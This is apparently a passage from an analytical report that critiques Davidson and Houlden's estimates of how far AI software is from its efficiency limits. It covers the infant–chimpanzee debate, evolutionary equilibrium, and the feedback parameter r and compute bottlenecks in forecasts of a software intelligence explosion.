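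The three rows about data account for up to 8.5 of the 14 OOMs. The largest comes from applying the Chinchilla formula to the brain, and that saving can fall to zero if a second of experience counts as many data points instead of one. Without that row, the total is about 3 to 9 OOMs. AI systems would also have to obtain the better data. When a reader pointed out that much recent progress came from using up existing text, Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses. He doubts that AI systems will find anything as convenient as the internet, but thinks they might write material that teaches the necessary skills more directly.

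The other ranges are mostly guesses. A critic asked why fundamentally better algorithms should be worth 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson replied that he had interviewed various people about possible gains and how big each might be, then had others review the results. He called this range "especially ungrounded" and accepted that it should probably be much wider, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. After the exchange he added stronger warnings to the paper, which now describes the distance to the limits as a massive remaining uncertainty.

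He also defended including the guesses, saying that the interviews could have turned up no large improvement on the brain but turned up several plausible ones. That seems a fair reason to take the possibility of large improvements seriously, but it is a much weaker reason to prefer 10 OOMs to 6 or 20.

Past progress doesn't settle the matter either. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch found the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by about 2 OOMs in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. The reader who corrected the total objected that this measures progress at fixed ability, whereas the 4 to 10 OOMs are about raising ability at fixed compute. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument. He suggested training the best possible model today with only GPT-2's compute, then estimating how much compute the methods of GPT-2's time would have needed to match it.

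Another reader questioned whether a single number can describe the limit. Some algorithmic improvements change how compute grows with the size of a problem, so they don't reduce it by a fixed factor. For example, if one method takes n² steps and a better one takes n, the improvement is a thousandfold when n is 1,000 and a millionfold when n is a million. The distance to the limit would then depend on which problems we want AI to solve.

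### The exchange about infants and chimpanzees

The reader who found the 13 OOMs implausible agreed with most of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They expected that people spend at least 10% of their first decade building a model of the world, and that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of that process. If so, better schooling would make little difference to the total amount of learning a person needs.

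The author who replied conceded that 13 OOMs sounded like a lot, but said that rough estimates of the separate gains easily came to more than 8 OOMs beyond human learning. The author then asked whether the reader was denying only that the early years could be improved, and would accept that learning from age five or six could be orders of magnitude more efficient. The author added that none of this addressed the brain's shortage of data relative to its number of synapses.

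The reader answered that the first year or two of human learning seemed to be mostly in evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that natural selection has little left to improve. As evidence, they cited Henrich's discussion of similarities between young humans and chimpanzees in *The Secret of Our Success*. They thought learning at around age ten was far from equilibrium, and guessed that they believed more of the valuable learning happens in the first two years than others in the discussion did.

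A second reader disagreed, saying that evolution had probably optimised human learning, but not enough to justify a limit below 13 OOMs. They did not think humans were in equilibrium, so there were probably improvements left to find. They also distrusted Henrich's evidence, because the study they had in mind compared the best chimpanzees with fairly average people. They didn't think the two species were wildly different, and would usually put chimpanzees' effective compute one to two OOMs lower than humans'. They thought the most valuable learning happened throughout the period from birth to 25, especially from 2 to 7 and from 13 to 25.

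The figure of one to two OOMs is the usual guess of one person, who cited no source and used it to argue that humans and chimpanzees differ more than Henrich suggests. It is close to the estimates from brain size and learning time, but it adds no evidence for them.

Henrich's wider thesis could be true even if human infants learn quite differently from chimpanzee infants. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, summarise it as a claim about accumulated culture, not individual smartness.

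### Does evolutionary equilibrium imply a limit?

The evidence that infants of the two species learn alike is thin. The second reader's complaint about selected chimpanzees applies well to Ayumu, the chimpanzee best known from the numeral experiments, but not to the 106 sanctuary chimpanzees that Herrmann and colleagues tested. But their study compared toddlers with much older chimpanzees, so it can't show how fast either species learns in its first two years.

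Even close similarity would not establish that evolution had found the best design. Two related species may learn in similar ways because they inherited the same design and neither could evolve a better one. Natural selection works through small changes, so it can't easily reach a better design when the intermediate steps are worse. Davidson and Houlden give the example of a nerve in giraffes that runs down the neck and back up again, ending close to where it started. An engineer could remove this detour, but it has survived a very long period of selection.

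Natural selection also does not minimise FLOP. An infant's brain has to grow on limited food, survive injury and start working before it is finished. The best learning process under those conditions might be far from the best use of a data centre. Software doesn't have to fit into a skull or be built from the instructions in a genome, which holds at most about 1e9 bits. AI developers can also use learning rules that adjust an entire network at once. But they face other constraints, such as the time chips take to move data to and from memory, and evolution had the advantage of developing the brain's tissue and learning rules together.

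The brain's energy use shows that what is optimal for an animal can be far from what physics permits. Davidson assumes the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, or 5e13 FLOP per joule, slightly better than today's chips. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, would allow about 3e19 FLOP per joule. Animals have limited energy, so selection for efficiency should have been strong, yet the brain is still nearly 6 OOMs from that limit. This comparison is about hardware, and software could have less room to improve.

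The first reader's argument is stronger than the reply implied, at least on the question of how little compute software could need to reproduce human ability. Suppose better software can't reduce the compute needed for the first 2 years of a 30-year upbringing. Even if it eliminated the compute for the other 28 years, the total would fall only fifteenfold, or 1.2 OOMs. If it couldn't improve the first five years, the maximum reduction would be sixfold. For a reduction of 4 OOMs, the part that software can't improve would have to last no more than about a day. These are this report's own calculations, and they assume that every year of learning takes the same amount of compute.

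Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by applying their 4 to 10 OOMs to how much more ability software could get from the same compute. A learner that uses two of its 30 years' worth of compute to build a basic model of the world can still make better use of the other 28. A developer could also train that basic model once and copy it into many systems, whereas every child has to learn it from scratch.

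The equilibrium argument is strongest against gains that evolution could have reached by small genetic changes, so it gives some reason to doubt the rows for human variation and better learning algorithms. Davidson and Houlden think that combining the best human mutations might add more than 100 IQ points. That would be surprising if selection had nothing left to improve, unless those mutations have other drawbacks. The argument applies much less to data. No infant had the chance to learn from thousands of years of carefully prepared lessons, so selection never acted on the ability to do so.

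Rejecting the argument doesn't confirm the 13 OOMs. If humans are not in equilibrium, there is some room for improvement, but it might be a factor of three or a factor of a billion. The second reader was right that we can't get a tight limit from evolution, but for the same reason we can't infer from it that the limit is far away.

### The gap as a unit of distance

The 4 to 10 OOMs above human learning equal 4 to 10 chimpanzee-human gaps if that gap is 1 OOM, or 2 to 5 if it is 2 OOMs. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that software at its limits would be several times as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

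The human advantage over chimpanzees comes mostly from more raw compute, through a larger brain and a longer childhood. The limits of software concern efficiency with compute held fixed, so only the efficiency part of the gap is directly comparable. Given the evidence on cells, genes and learning experiments, the easiest estimate to defend for that part is a factor of 1 to 3, or at most about 0.5 OOMs. Evolution may therefore have found very little of the kind of improvement that Forethought expects to be worth 4 to 10 OOMs, and the gap provides almost no precedent for it.

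Equal increases in effective compute also need not bring equal increases in ability. Under the Chinchilla formula with its 2022 coefficients, each OOM removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the first OOM removes about 30% of the original amount and the tenth removes about 1%. Later OOMs may still be valuable, because a small fall in loss might bring an important new skill, but the formula gives no reason to count all OOMs as equal.

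The start of cumulative culture may also have made the step from chimpanzee to human unusual, as Pope argued. The conversion rates from the earlier chapters don't settle the question either. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, Greenblatt's rate for language models, 4 to 10 OOMs would equal 5 to 12 SDs. At 4.9 SDs per OOM, the rate based on human brain size, they would equal 20 to 49 SDs, far outside the range where SDs mean much.

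Greenblatt's conversion also puts part of each OOM into more copies and faster thinking. On that basis, Davidson and Houlden imagine a millionfold increase (six OOMs) turning 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts into 30 million. Each would think four times as fast as before and be about three times as far above a top expert as a top expert is above a median one. That would be an enormous change, but it doesn't resemble repeating the step from ape to human six times.

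If the estimate for the human brain is right, a learner can reach human ability with about 1e24 FLOP. This supports the first part of Forethought's distance, the 4 or 5 OOMs between inefficient AI training and human learning. The chimpanzee adds a second data point, below the human one. Neither point shows how far software can improve beyond human learning.

### How the ceiling affects the forecast

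Davidson and Houlden use how far software is from its limits in a model of what would happen after AI takes over AI research, with compute held constant. In the model, better software makes the AIs doing the research more productive, and they produce better software. A doubling of software is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Each software doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the researchers' ability.

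Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2. They start from 1.4, based on Epoch's data on image recognition. They double this because efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements that people will have found before ASARA arrives.

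That last step already depends on the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and that r falls steadily to zero along the way. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, or about 0.5 over the 3 OOMs they subtract. If the limits were only 5 OOMs away, the same method would lower r by 1.0, to 0.7, so progress would slow from the start. If they were 20 OOMs away, r would be about 1.4. The figures for 5 and 20 OOMs are this report's own calculations.

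After ASARA, r continues to fall linearly with the number of doublings and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit. Progress then continues more and more slowly. The table shows how many OOMs of progress come before the slowdown for different starting values of r, again by this report's calculation.

| Starting value of r | Share of the distance before progress slows | Limit 6 OOMs away | Limit 11 OOMs away | Limit 16 OOMs away |
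|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (lowest) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 (median) | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 (highest) | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

At the median values, the acceleration lasts for 1.8 OOMs, which is within the one-to-two-OOM range for the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The straight-line fall in r is a convenient assumption, and Davidson and Houlden say that returns could instead worsen much sooner, or stay near their present level until software is within an OOM of its limits.

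To forecast, they run the model many times with values drawn from their ranges. The starting speed of software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. They find about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. The chances of the same progress within four months are about 40% and 10%. A year of AI progress here means what better software and more compute together have recently produced in a year, or about one OOM of effective compute.

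At the median values, most of the speed comes from the initial boost rather than the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making software progress 8 times as fast would give 4 years' worth of AI progress per year even if it never accelerated further. Running their equations with all the median values gives about 4.3 years' worth in the first year, and the pace rises by only about 30% before it starts to fall.

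The same calculation shows how the first reader's objection would change the forecast. If software could not improve at all beyond human learning, the limit would be 4 OOMs beyond ASARA. The first year would still bring about 2.7 years' worth of progress, down from 4.3, but ten years' worth would be impossible at any speed.

Davidson's own test of a higher ceiling supports the same conclusion. When he raised the upper end of the range above human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs, the chance of more than three years of progress in one year hardly changed, and the chance of more than ten years rose from roughly 15% to roughly 25%. He also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA, so that it starts further from the limits and with a higher r. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%.

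### Compute bottlenecks and other forecasts

Davidson and Houlden describe Erdil and Barnett (2025) as sceptical that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress, or about one chimpanzee–human gap on the low estimate. Greenblatt forecasts 6 OOMs in the first year, which falls between Davidson and Houlden's three-year and ten-year results. That would cover the entire distance to the limits on the lowest estimate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated an even faster transition, over days or weeks, as plausible.

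Much of the disagreement is about whether AI researchers would run out of compute for experiments. New ideas for training AI usually need testing, and extra researchers can't test more of them if all the chips are in use. Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and compute contribute equally to research and that more of one can always make up for less of the other. They acknowledge that this assumption is important. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, millions of extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

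An automated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports an estimate in which compute contributes about two-thirds. This cuts the returns to research labour about threefold, to below 1, so progress would slow after the initial boost. The summary is second-hand evidence, and the estimate relies on a rough proxy for AI laboratories' inputs and outputs.

Using the two-thirds share in Davidson and Houlden's formula, with their other median values unchanged, lowers the starting r from 1.2 to 0.8 and the estimated initial speed-up from about 15 to about 6. Even with a speed-up of 6, the first year would bring only about two years' worth of AI progress. This report's calculation suggests that a plausible change in the importance of compute affects first-year progress more than removing all room for software to improve beyond human learning.

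Some evidence suggests that compute matters less. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, thought that a tenth as much compute would slow them down by 40%. In a simple version of the formula, a two-thirds share for compute implies a slowdown of nearly 80%, and even an equal share implies almost 70%. But the researchers were guessing about a modest change to their present jobs. ASARA would apply 900 times as much labour to the same stock of chips, a much higher ratio of labour to compute than anyone has worked with.

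Even if software reached a limit, better hardware could keep improving AI. Forethought estimates that better chip technology could add about 6 OOMs of effective compute, and that making more chips could add another 5 using solar energy captured on Earth. These gains would come more slowly than software gains. Davidson and colleagues say that training a new leading model takes about three months, while building new chip factories takes years. If software reached its ceiling early, progress could slow for a while and then pick up again as hardware improved.

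Researchers could test some of these questions before any intelligence explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much their progress depends on compute. It also suggests measuring the contributions of better data and better algorithms separately. These results would improve the estimates of r and of the data rows in the list of gains, though estimates of the last few OOMs before the limit would still be guesswork.
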